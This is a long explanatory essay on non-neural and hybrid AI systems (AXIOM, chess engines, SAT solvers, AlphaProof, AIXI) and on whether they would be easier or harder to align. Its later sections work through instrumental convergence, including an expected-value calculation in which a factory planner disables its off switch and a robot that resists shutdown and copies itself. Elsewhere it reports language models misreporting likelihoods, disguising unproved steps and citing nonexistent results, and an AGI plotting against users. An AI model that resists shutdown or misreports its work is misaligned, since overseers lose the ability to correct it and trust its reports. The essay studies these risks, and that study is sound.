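BPL needs so little data because its designers built in a great deal of knowledge about pens and strokes. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake et al., 2019) calls these assumptions "controversial but so far necessary" for learning from so few alphabets. The assumptions also make BPL specific to handwriting. *Bayesian Inverse Graphics for Few-Shot Concept Learning* (Arriaga et al., 2024) notes that BPL cannot be applied directly to three-dimensional objects in realistic light.

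### AXIOM and the simple games

AXIOM (Heins et al., 2025) learns to play video games from the pixels on the screen without neural networks or gradient descent. It combines four mixture models. A mixture model assumes that each observation comes from one of several sources and calculates which source is most likely.

AXIOM's first model groups pixels into objects, each with a position, colour and shape. The second sorts the objects into types, so that what AXIOM learns about one ball applies to other balls. The third stores simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth uses the player's action and the objects nearby to predict which motion comes next and whether the player gains or loses points.

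All four models start small and grow. When something new happens, AXIOM adds a source if no existing one explains it well enough. Every 500 frames, it tries merging similar sources in the fourth model. After AXIOM has lost points by missing the ball at several places along the bottom of the screen, a merge can produce the general rule that missing the ball loses points. To choose an action, AXIOM simulates many possible sequences of moves and favours those it expects to earn points or provide useful information.

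Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two neural systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games they had designed for the comparison. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn a game. AXIOM scored higher than both rivals on six games, sometimes by a wide margin. On a game called Hunt, it scored 206, while BBF scored 4 and DreamerV3 scored 6. It tied with the better rival on two games and came last on the other two, although the researchers write in the paper's text that it at least matched both rivals on every game. AXIOM had 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

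The games suited AXIOM's assumptions because their objects are single-coloured, move smoothly and seldom interact. Heins and colleagues name the hand-built assumptions as the main limitation, and they left Atari games and Minecraft to future work. Given 100,000 steps, BBF matched the performance on Hunt that AXIOM had reached in 10,000, so part of AXIOM's advantage was that it learned faster.

Neural systems have also improved since. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of data, while AXIOM started each game with only its built-in assumptions, so the two results measure different kinds of efficiency. AXIOM's developer, VERSES AI, announced in June 2026 that it was discontinuing its AI operations. The approach thereby loses its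 main commercial backer, but this is weak evidence about whether it could work.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Several newer systems use a language model to write the probabilistic program. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes work of this kind that translates ordinary sentences into programs that a computer can combine with a physics simulator.

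*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses the language model more narrowly. Its system, MDA, keeps a pool of candidate models of some process, such as a chemical reaction, and weighs them using Bayes' rule. It then picks the experiment for which the candidates' predictions differ most, runs it and updates the weights. MDA uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, only to suggest new candidates when even the best existing one predicts badly, and it gives those suggestions weight only as far as they fit the data.

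In Murphy's chemistry tests, MDA had to find the formula for a simulated reaction's speed from seven quantities, including temperature and acidity. It started with three measurements and chose 22 more. Overall, it predicted new experiments better than both a system that combined a language model with evolutionary search and a language model that predicted the results directly.

The results for individual reactions were less clear-cut. In one reaction, after 15 measurements, MDA had found the true formula multiplied by three unnecessary factors. It passed because its error was 0.033, below the limit of 0.05, while the rival's error was 0.750. In another reaction, MDA settled on the wrong formula and failed with an error of 0.115, while the rival passed with 0.018.

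OneLife applies a similar idea to a whole game world. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) let a system explore a survival game once, with no score or goal. A language model then wrote possible laws of the game as short pieces of code. Each law has a condition and an effect, which can be uncertain. For example, one law gives the probability of each place a nearby zombie might move to. OneLife adjusts each law's weight until the laws together predict what happened, which pushes the weights of wrong laws towards zero.

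OneLife modelled 16 of 23 tested situations better than a strong earlier system. It is a hybrid because it relies on a language model and sets the weights by gradient descent. In one respect its task was easier than AXIOM's, because it did not have to interpret pixels. Khan and colleagues gave it the game state as a structured list of objects.

### What explicit probabilities offer for alignment

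Engineers can find and change individual parts of such a model. When Heins and colleagues changed the colour of every object halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the objects as new types and its score fell for a while. Colour and shape are separate variables in the model, so the researchers could have it recognise objects by shape alone, which restored its performance.

A variable's name can mislead, however. Murphy's system added a part labelled "insulin memory" to its model of a simulated diabetic patient. Murphy judges such models by their predictions, because models with different hidden parts can predict equally well. The "insulin memory" part may therefore help to forecast blood sugar without having an exact counterpart in the patient.

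Developers can base rules on the uncertainty a system reports. For example, they could require it to consult a person whenever it estimates the chance that a plan will injure someone at more than one in 10,000. Uncertainty can also guide exploration, but someone has to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for information. In a road-crossing game, AXIOM kept walking into traffic because it was designed to seek new information, and it scored a total of −68. A version that didn't seek new information scored −7, the best result of any version, because it stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions.

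A third attraction is that the model of the world can be separate from the goal. OneLife learned its laws without any reward, and Khan and colleagues then used them to compare strategies for several tasks. A developer could inspect what such a system predicts before giving it a goal, or change the goal without retraining the rest of the system. Some researchers would build systems that don't pursue goals at all, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI". Others would use the same backward reasoning, from effects to causes, to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

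The separation is a design choice, and many probabilistic systems lack it. AXIOM predicts points in the same model that predicts how objects interact. The agent in *Language and Experience* (2025) keeps a posterior over programs that contain both a game's rules and its conditions for winning.

### Who supplies the hypotheses, and what inference costs

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the hypotheses it is given. Suppose a machine makes a coin always alternate between heads and tails. After 100 tosses, the program with unknown bias will be almost sure that p is close to 0.5 and will give the next toss about a 50% chance of heads, even though anyone who noticed the pattern would know the result in advance. The program misses the pattern because no value of p represents alternation. For alignment, this is the most serious weakness of stated uncertainty, since the stated figure leaves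 out the possibility that every hypothesis is wrong.

MDA's check on its best candidate partly remedies this, but only if it tests the right property. The coin program would pass a test of the share of heads but fail a test of how often heads follows tails.

A broader set of hypotheses makes such mistakes less likely but inference harder. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey, describes the same trade-off in languages for learning concepts, where a specialised language makes the search more efficient but is more rigid. BPL and AXIOM are both at the specialised end. Language models can suggest hypotheses about almost anything, but they may share blind spots with the people whose writing they learned from. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* that language models rewarded for a high marginal likelihood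 can learn to write programs that misreport it.

Inference takes a lot of computation even in small worlds. AXIOM takes about 18 milliseconds to update its model after each step of a game, but 252 to 534 milliseconds to plan the next move on a powerful graphics processor. That is still faster than DreamerV3, but a city has far more objects and interactions than an arcade screen. Murphy hopes to reduce the computation with amortised inference, which usually means training a neural network to estimate the posterior directly instead of calculating it each time. A large probabilistic system might then depend on one network for its hypotheses and another for its probabilities, with only the model between them readable.

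## Systems that rely on search and logic

AXIOM and Schema both choose moves in a game by simulating what might happen next. This technique, called look-ahead search, is much older than either system. It requires the rules of the problem, a way to score situations and enough computing time, but no learning. Chess is the best case to study, because programmers have built very strong chess programs both with and without neural networks and have measured the difference.

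### Looking ahead in chess

A chess program lists every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each, and so on, building a tree in which each branch is a move. As in program synthesis, the search grows as breadth^depth, which here is b^d for b legal moves per position and a search d moves deep, counting both players' moves.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two turns ahead means examining 35² = 1,225 positions. Looking four turns ahead means examining 1.5 million, and eight turns 2.3 trillion. A computer that examined 200 million positions a second would need about three hours to look eight turns ahead and more than 500 years to look twelve turns ahead.

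Most games last far longer than that, so the program has to stop early and use a formula, called an evaluation function, to estimate who is winning. A crude one gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and subtracts Black's total from White's. The program scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest.

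Pruning lets the program skip branches that cannot change its choice. Suppose White has two possible moves, and Black's best reply to the first leaves White a pawn ahead, for a score of +1. The program then finds that one of Black's replies to the second move wins a knight, for a score of −3. It can drop the second move without checking Black's other replies, because Black can already hold White to −3 and the first move guarantees +1. This method, alpha–beta search, always gives the same answer as searching the whole tree. If the program tries the best moves first, it examines about 2 × b^(d/2) positions. Looking twelve turns ahead then takes 3.7 billion positions, or about 18 seconds on the same computer. Real programs can only guess which moves are best, so they have to examine more positions than this.

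### Hand-written scores give way to learned ones

IBM's Deep Blue, which contained no neural network, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Its designers' slides for the Hot Chips conference describe 30 computers with 16 chess chips each, which together examined an average of 200 million positions a second. The designers wanted the evaluation function to include every consideration found in chess books and remedies for every known weakness of chess computers, and it ended up with about 8,000 parts. They set many of its values by analysing thousands of games between masters, and a grandmaster helped to tune it.

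Stockfish, a free program first released in 2008, brought the same design to ordinary computers. In 2014 it played Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-best player, who had help from an older chess program in two games and a one-pawn head start in two others. Nakamura lost both halves of the match, which showed that hand-written evaluation and fast search were enough for superhuman chess.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, indicating how promising it looks, and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero uses these in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more deeply instead of looking equally far along every branch. In each round, the program follows the tree down from the current position, at every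 step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier rounds that tried the move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of rounds that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that tried this move, and c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has tried less. When the program reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for every move that led there.

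Suppose c is 1 and 100 rounds have passed through a position. Move A has an average result of 0.55, a probability of 0.4 and 60 tries, so its value is 0.55 + 0.4 × 10/61 ≈ 0.62. Move B has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and only 9 tries, so its value is 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.80. The next round tries B, even though A has the higher average so far. If B keeps doing worse, its value falls and the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from earlier versions, which evaluated a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game.

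*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. In 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised AI chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so the match was not a fair comparison of the two designs. But it showed that better judgement of positions can make up for examining almost 900 times fewer of them.

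On August 6, 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced the chess program's evaluation with a neural network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, but kept its alpha–beta search. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of starting again. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on millions of positions, using evaluations from moderate-depth searches. The network thus learned to estimate the results of those searches without running them.

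Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined just over 50 million positions a second, half as many as before. It still took 63% of the points in a test of 60,000 games against the version with hand-written evaluation, an advantage of 93 points on chess's Elo rating scale. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the full release the following month, was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11.

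Stockfish's developers kept the old hand-written evaluation alongside the neural network, partly in the hope that it would lead to improvements in the network or the search. It didn't, and they removed it in July 2023. According to their explanation, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the code made up about a quarter of Stockfish, but the program used it only when one side was far ahead, and removing it weakened the program by about 2 Elo points. Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration* puts the hand-written evaluation, used by itself, about 250 Elo points below the network. A player with that advantage would be expected to score about 81% of the available points in a match.

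Chess engines have continued to rely on search. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 examines more than 500 million positions a second. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more Elo points with a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions. Another neural network, from the AlphaZero-style program Leela Chess Zero, supplied the scores for that training.

Chess engines still use some human knowledge. Developers choose some of the network's inputs, such as which pieces are under threat, and tune the search by hand. But the judgement of who is winning, which Deep Blue's designers had spelled out in 8,000 parts, now comes from learned weights. This is a discouraging precedent for a non-neural route to transformative AI, because the explicit approach was good enough to beat every human and its own developers still abandoned it once a learned replacement was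 fast enough.

Chess also suits search unusually well. Its rules determine exactly what each move will do, so a program can look ahead without mispredicting the consequences. Outside games, a planner needs a world model to predict the consequences of its actions, and errors in the model can build up with every step.

### Solvers that can prove there is no answer

A chess program usually stops searching before it reaches the end of the game, so its choice of move is an informed guess. But a logical solver can settle some questions completely. The best-known kind, a SAT solver, takes a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. It then either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist.

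Take two variables, A and B, and four conditions:

1. A or B is true.
2. A is true or B is false.
3. A is false or B is true.
4. A is false or B is false.

The solver first tries making A true. Condition 3 then requires B to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false, so A cannot be true. If A is false, condition 1 requires B to be true and condition 2 requires it to be false, so A cannot be false either. The record of these steps is a proof that no answer exists. Another program can check the proof, so people don't have to trust the solver.

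With n variables there are 2^n combinations, so 300 variables give more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. Modern solvers often avoid checking most of them by turning each contradiction they find into a new condition, which rules out every other combination that would fail for the same reason. Engineers use such solvers on some problems with millions of variables, but the solvers still can't handle some much smaller problems. Their proofs can also be very long, and one takes up 200 terabytes.

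Most mathematics doesn't reduce to a finite list of true-or-false choices. For more general proofs, mathematicians use proof checkers such as Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs. A user builds a proof in Lean by applying tactics, small programs that each carry out a step of reasoning. For example, to prove "Q and P" from "P and Q", one tactic splits the goal into proving Q and proving P, and others prove each part from the assumption. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks that the finished proof follows from the axioms. A SAT solver always reaches an answer given enough time, but a search for a Lean proof may fail even if the statement is true.

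Some automated theorem provers use no neural network. *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (2026) cites a result in which a Lean tactic called grind solved 79 of 244 problems by itself. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in solver, proved 95 of the 244 without any proof steps supplied, after the problems were translated into Dafny. These tools are among the strongest purely non-neural reasoners available, but the best systems now add a neural network.

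### AlphaProof and its successors

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion weights that takes the current state of a Lean proof as input. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. The rest of the system is not neural. A tree search selects which suggestions to explore, Lean carries them out, and Lean's kernel checks the result.

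At any point in the tree, the search needs only one tactic that works. Unlike a chess move, though, a tactic can split the goal into several parts, and the search must then prove them all. AlphaProof therefore scores a set of goals by the one that needs the most steps to prove.

To create training problems for AlphaProof, the researchers used a version of the Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but each was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. Lean checked these attempts, and the results provided the feedback for training.

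At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each of its solutions, far longer than contestants have.

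Hubert and colleagues also measured the gains from more computation on two sets of competition problems. The first two rows of the table show results with tree search alone. The other two show results when AlphaProof also trained on variations of each problem before searching for a proof.

| Average computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
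| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Further training, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer raised the solve rate by 10 to 12 percentage points. After the main training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions of the network could not match that even with far more search. As in chess, learning made each step of the search more effective.

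The systems that followed in 2026 give more of the work to general language models. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, in which a Gemini model writes and revises whole proofs in Lean. The full version can also call on AlphaProof and runs an evolutionary search over unfinished proofs. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic version that only alternated between the language model and Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the harder ones. The researchers tested the basic version only on problems that the full version had already solved, so the comparison may understate what the basic version can do.

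*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model convenient access to Lean and lets it keep trying, without telling it how to divide up the problem or search for a proof. The system still works by trial and error, but the model now directs the search. On five of the Erdős problems, it did at least as well as the full AlphaProof Nexus using the same language model, at the same or lower cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it also settled eight of 236 problems listed as open.

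Some designers still program the search explicitly. *LEVER* (2026) describes a system that keeps a graph of unproved goals and chooses which to expand. Aristotle uses Monte Carlo tree search, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits it with a gold-medal performance at the 2025 Olympiad. Results from *h1* suggest that much of this search structure becomes unnecessary as language models improve.

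All these systems still use a proof checker, although it does a small share of the computing. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that proved 670 of 672 Putnam problems with an openly available language model. The model took 86% of the running time, and Lean's checks took 9%.

The checker matters because the neural part is unreliable. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that in failed attempts the model often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other attempts it relied on "established" results that did not exist. Lean accepted none of these as finished proofs, so nobody had to trust the model's account of its work.

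However, Lean checks a proof only against the theorem as written. Moalla and colleagues' system quickly disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem mathematicians had already proved, because the formal version left out a condition.

### AIXI, an ideal agent without a neural network

Chess programs and theorem provers get their rules from people. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would have to work out the rules of its world for itself and then plan perfectly. AIXI extends look-ahead search to every world that a computer could simulate. At step k it chooses the action

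aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ[q] 2^−ℓ(q)

The square brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over, and the last sum includes only programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The terms have the following meanings:

- a, o and r are the agent's action, what it then observes, and the reward it receives, which is a number. The small letters mark the step, and m is the last step in the plan.
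- q is a program that describes a possible world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U is a universal computer, one that can run any program.
- Σ[q] 2^−ℓ(q) adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions. Any program that conflicts with what the agent has already seen drops out. The weights are the short-program prior used in program synthesis, extended to worlds that respond to what the agent does.
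- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end of the plan.
- The alternating maxima and sums form a search tree like the one in chess. AIXI picks its best action at each maximum. At each sum it averages over the ways the world might respond, where a chess program would assume the opponent's best reply.

Suppose AIXI plans a single step and only two programs fit everything it has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−12, a ratio of four to one, so the shorter program has a probability of 80%. Going left earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct and nothing otherwise. Going right earns 5 if the longer program is correct and nothing otherwise. The average reward is 0.8 for left and 1.0 for right, so AIXI goes right, even though it will probably get nothing.

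No computer can run AIXI. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that AIXI would have to consider infinitely many programs. It would also have to know which of them will ever produce the next observation. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls AIXI "only asymptotically computable". This means a computer could keep improving its estimate of the right action but could not, in general, tell when the estimate was good enough to use.

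Practical versions of AIXI have to restrict the set of programs and sample the search tree. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) cites one from 2011, which planned with a Monte Carlo method and learned a few small games. One of its designers was David Silver, who later worked on AlphaZero and AlphaProof.

AIXI is now used mainly as a standard for comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as the upper limit of a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable worlds, giving simpler worlds more weight. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls the theory complete because it leaves almost nothing for a designer to specify. But the choice of U, the universal Turing machine, matters a great deal. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some choices make AIXI follow a fixed routine indefinitely, because they give a high probability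 to worlds that punish any departure from it.

The formula also treats the agent as separate from its world. The programs q describe what happens in response to AIXI's actions, but no program can compute AIXI, so none of them can contain it. A real system runs on a machine that its own actions could damage or change, so conclusions about AIXI do not automatically apply to real systems.

AIXI is useful for thinking about alignment without neural networks because its formula specifies its prior, its planning and its goal. It has no weights and is not trained by gradient descent. If such an agent would seize control of its reward signal, for example, the cause must lie in what it maximises or how it plans, and replacing neural networks with readable code would not remove that cause.

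## Would alignment be easier, much the same or harder?

An agent like AIXI, with no neural network, could still pursue the wrong thing, but that leaves open whether a real non-neural system would be easier or harder to align than a language model. People who have thought about this hold three positions, and some hold more than one. Steve Omohundro, for example, argued in 2008 that advanced AI of any design would be dangerous by default, and in 2023 that developers could control it with mathematical proof. These claims are compatible because two kinds of system may be equally dangerous by default while one is easier to make safe.

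### The case that it would be easier

Developers never write down what a neural network knows or aims for, so they have to work out both afterwards. Supporters of explicit designs would rather know both from the start. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, prefers systems built from semantically well-defined components, meaning that an engineer can say exactly what each part stands for. Case and Danger have a similar hope for systems like AlexNot, in which a person can read every step. Max Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proof, because a correct proof that a system cannot do something holds however clever the system is.

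Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A transformative system could consist of explicit parts, and the parts would keep definite, known meanings even in a system that large.
2. People could therefore read the system and find out what it believes and what it is about to do.
3. Its developers could write the goal in terms of those parts, instead of hoping that training produces it.
4. A computer could check a proof that the system stays within stated limits.
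5. A system that people can read, direct and prove things about is easier to align than one they can only train and test.

Understanding the system, giving it a goal and proving things about it all depend on its parts keeping their meanings. Suppose a hospital's developers write the rule "never injure a patient". The rule works only if some part of the system represents what people mean by injury. If that part's meaning has drifted, a reader will misunderstand the system, the goal will refer to the wrong thing, and a valid proof will guarantee something nobody wanted. Proof removes the need for anyone to understand the whole program, since a proof checker works whether or not the code is readable, but someone still has to understand the statement that was proved.

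MIRI once made a bet of this kind. In a 2019 talk, Paul Christiano said MIRI's outlook was that some kinds of AI look hard to align, so researchers should learn enough to build a kind that is easier. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had expected the big advances to come from methods that were neither neural networks nor traditional symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written rules. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in 2021 that the institute had thought its search for a more alignable approach would probably fail but was worth trying because of the possible benefit.

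Bensinger's main concern was time. He thought computer scientists could achieve almost any practical goal given long enough, including aligning deep networks. But he expected at most a few years between the first AGI and a catastrophe caused by somebody's misaligned system. On this view, a paradigm can be easier simply because people could align it in that time.

### The case that it would be much the same

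In 2008, Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist attempts to switch it off, try to copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources, because all of these would help it to play and win. Nick Bostrom later named the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as surviving, keeping their goals unchanged and gaining resources.

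A short calculation shows how this happens. Take a planner that earns one point for every day it runs a factory and adds up its points over 1,000 days. Each morning there is a 1% chance that its owners switch it off for good. If it simply does its work, its expected total is

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 points

Now suppose the planner could spend the first ten days disabling the switch, earning nothing during that time. It has a 90% chance of getting through those ten days (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), after which it collects 990 points. Its expected total is about 895, so it disables the switch. It would do the same if it earned its points by curing diseases, and the calculation is the same whether its knowledge is stored in weights, code or logical rules.

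The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system capable enough to transform the world will choose its actions for their long-term effects on the world.
2. High ability can go with almost any goal, so making a system more capable does not correct its goal.
3. Nobody knows how to state a goal that covers everything people care about, in any format.
4. For most goals, it helps to stay switched on, resist changes to the goal and gain resources.
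5. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal will therefore come into conflict with people, whatever it is made of.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, is the best-known statement of the pessimistic conclusion. But Yudkowsky does not fit neatly among those who think alignment would be much the same without neural networks, because MIRI also regards deep learning as especially hard to align. People who hold that view must also argue that such differences matter less than the problem both kinds of system share, which is that a capable system may pursue the wrong goal.

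The most disputable premise is that a transformative system must give weight to long-term effects. If the factory planner counts only the next ten days, working has an expected score of about 9.5 points and disabling the switch has an expected score of zero, so the planner leaves the switch alone. A SAT solver is even less likely to interfere, because its search covers only the variables in the problem, which do not include the off switch. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who worked on probabilistic programming as a doctoral student at MIT and comments online as xuan, does not think powerful AI will necessarily optimise for anything in Bostrom's sense. Tan thinks that superintelligence, if it comes, is more likely to take the form of many AI services than of one agent with a plan for the world, and that developers should avoid building such an agent if they can.

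A system could also care about results, but not only about results. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, defends this possibility in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their full intelligence to be one, without treating friendship as a rule to get around. Byrnes expects that an AI could have such preferences too, alongside some about the distant future.

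One commenter on the essay doubted that such preferences would last. The commenter argued that an AI that wants more people to be alive will build successors that want the same, but an AI that only objects to committing murder itself has no such reason to pass the objection on. Similarly, someone disgusted by insects may be happy for somebody else to pick them up. Byrnes answered that an AI could want the world to keep a certain property continuously, such as its owner being in control. It would then have a reason to build successors with the same wish, but no reason to seize power now and hand it back later.

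### The case that it would be harder

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to produce systems that would secretly plot against their users, though he does not think language models do. He imagines "brain-like AGI", which would learn and plan as human brains do. It would use a kind of reinforcement learning in which the system predicts the results of its actions and learns to judge which situations lead to reward. He thinks its safety would be more like that of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules of its games, than that of a language model.

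In pretraining, a language model learns to produce the words that people write in a given context, so what it observes turns directly into what it does. According to Byrnes, this strange mechanism has no counterpart in the brain and explains both why language models are capable and why they are fairly pleasant.

Byrnes illustrates the point with invented numbers. A network with random weights might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on ratings raises it to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. If each doubling counts as one bit, pretraining contributes about 156 bits and everything after it about 8, so imitation would supply 95% of the improvement. Byrnes himself puts the share at 99%, but warns that it could fall as developers do more of the later training.

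He uses pie charts to explain how imitating people shapes a model's behaviour. Suppose, with made-up figures, that pretraining leaves a model with 60% sincerely kind behaviour, 1% pretended kindness, and 39% rude or incoherent behaviour. Training on people's ratings then removes the rude or incoherent behaviour. Raters cannot tell sincere kindness from pretence, so the ratio between them stays at 60 to 1 and pretence rises to 1.6% of the total. That share is tolerably small because the people whose writing the model imitated were mostly not pretending. A system that never imitated anyone would not start with the 60% of sincerely kind behaviour.

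An AI without social instincts could still learn about people by watching them. In Byrnes's example, a man called Ahmed queues and gets an ice cream. Most people who see this also feel some pull to follow the norm and queue themselves. An observer without social instincts learns only that queuing leads to ice cream, and will queue if it wants one and sees no quicker way. It can know what Ahmed wants without caring about it, just as a hunter can understand an animal without caring what the animal wants.

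Byrnes's case comes to this:

1. Language models behave fairly well mainly because they learned to act by imitating people.
2. The next paradigm will not get its abilities that way. It will learn to plan for whatever its reward function scores highly.
3. Unless the reward function itself makes it care about people, such a system will treat them as tools or obstacles, and will be kind only while kindness pays.
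4. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make it care.
5. The paradigm will advance from obscurity to superhuman ability so quickly and cheaply that developers will get almost no practice with it.
6. Alignment will therefore be much harder than it is with language models.

The argument depends most on the new paradigm lacking imitation. Fast progress would make alignment harder, but a paradigm that progressed slowly would still be hard to align if the first four premises were true. *Foom & Doom 2* adds other difficulties. A brain-like system would keep learning while in use, so its plans and concepts could change after its developers had tested it. A weaker AI also could not easily supervise it by checking a small sample of its decisions. If the system had spent six months developing a business strategy, the supervisor would have to learn most of what the system had learned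 before judging a single decision.

In the essay, Byrnes expresses some hope about the reward function. He thinks a good one would look more like readable code than like a trained network, and guesses that the human genome builds compassion into the brain with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. His view is surprisingly close to that of people who want explicit goals. He revised his introductory series in January 2026 and, according to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, still considers designing the reward function a critical and unsolved problem despite recent progress in AI.

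### How fast a new paradigm might advance

Byrnes expects a much faster transition than most researchers do. He guesses that a brain-like system could reach human-level ability by learning on something like one consumer graphics card, using about a thousandth of the computation developers were spending on a language model in 2022. He expects at most two years, and about 30 person-years of research, between when the paradigm clearly matters and when superintelligence arrives. Shortly before then, he thinks, the paradigm may look like probabilistic programming does now, with a few good benchmark results, a few commercial uses and little attention from outside the field.

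AlphaZero is his model for such a jump. Getting a program that teaches itself to the level of a skilled player took a great deal of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. Language models became useful early by absorbing what people had already written. A paradigm without that head start would be worse than language models at nearly everything until it was close to overtaking them.

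Byrnes bases his computing estimate on his own view of what the brain calculates, and the estimate is easy to dispute. For example, the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a consumer graphics card. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, also objected to the idea of a sudden jump, arguing in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* that before anyone has a full AGI of the MuZero kind, they will have a less capable version, which would give people some time to study it.

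A new paradigm could also advance quickly even if it needed a lot of computing power. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that ChatGPT came five years after the invention of the transformer, the network design behind language models, and that most of that time was spent scaling up. A leading company could run a future paradigm in existing data centres, giving it enormous computing power almost at once. Developers would then have little time to practise on small versions. Even so, the essay predicts that progress will continue at roughly the old rate, without a sudden jump in ability, as the new paradigm takes over where language models stall.

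### What if the new system keeps a language model?

Byrnes describes his learner as a form of machine learning that constantly changes its weights, so it is not symbolic and, by the usual definition, might well be a neural network. His argument applies to a symbolic system only if that system also lacks the benefit of imitating people. AXIOM lacks it, because it learned its games without any human text, and a working version of AIXI would lack it too. Cyc is harder to classify, because people gave it a great deal of knowledge about human life. But the rule that people love their children only lets Cyc draw conclusions about parents, without giving it any affection for children.

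Many of the strongest hybrids contain a language model, and a transformative hybrid might keep one. Greenblatt expects a move towards MuZero-like systems to include language models as components. He also thinks that interpretability, training on human feedback and methods for controlling untrusted AI would carry over fairly directly. If he is right, the premise that imitation would be missing is false for the systems people are most likely to build.

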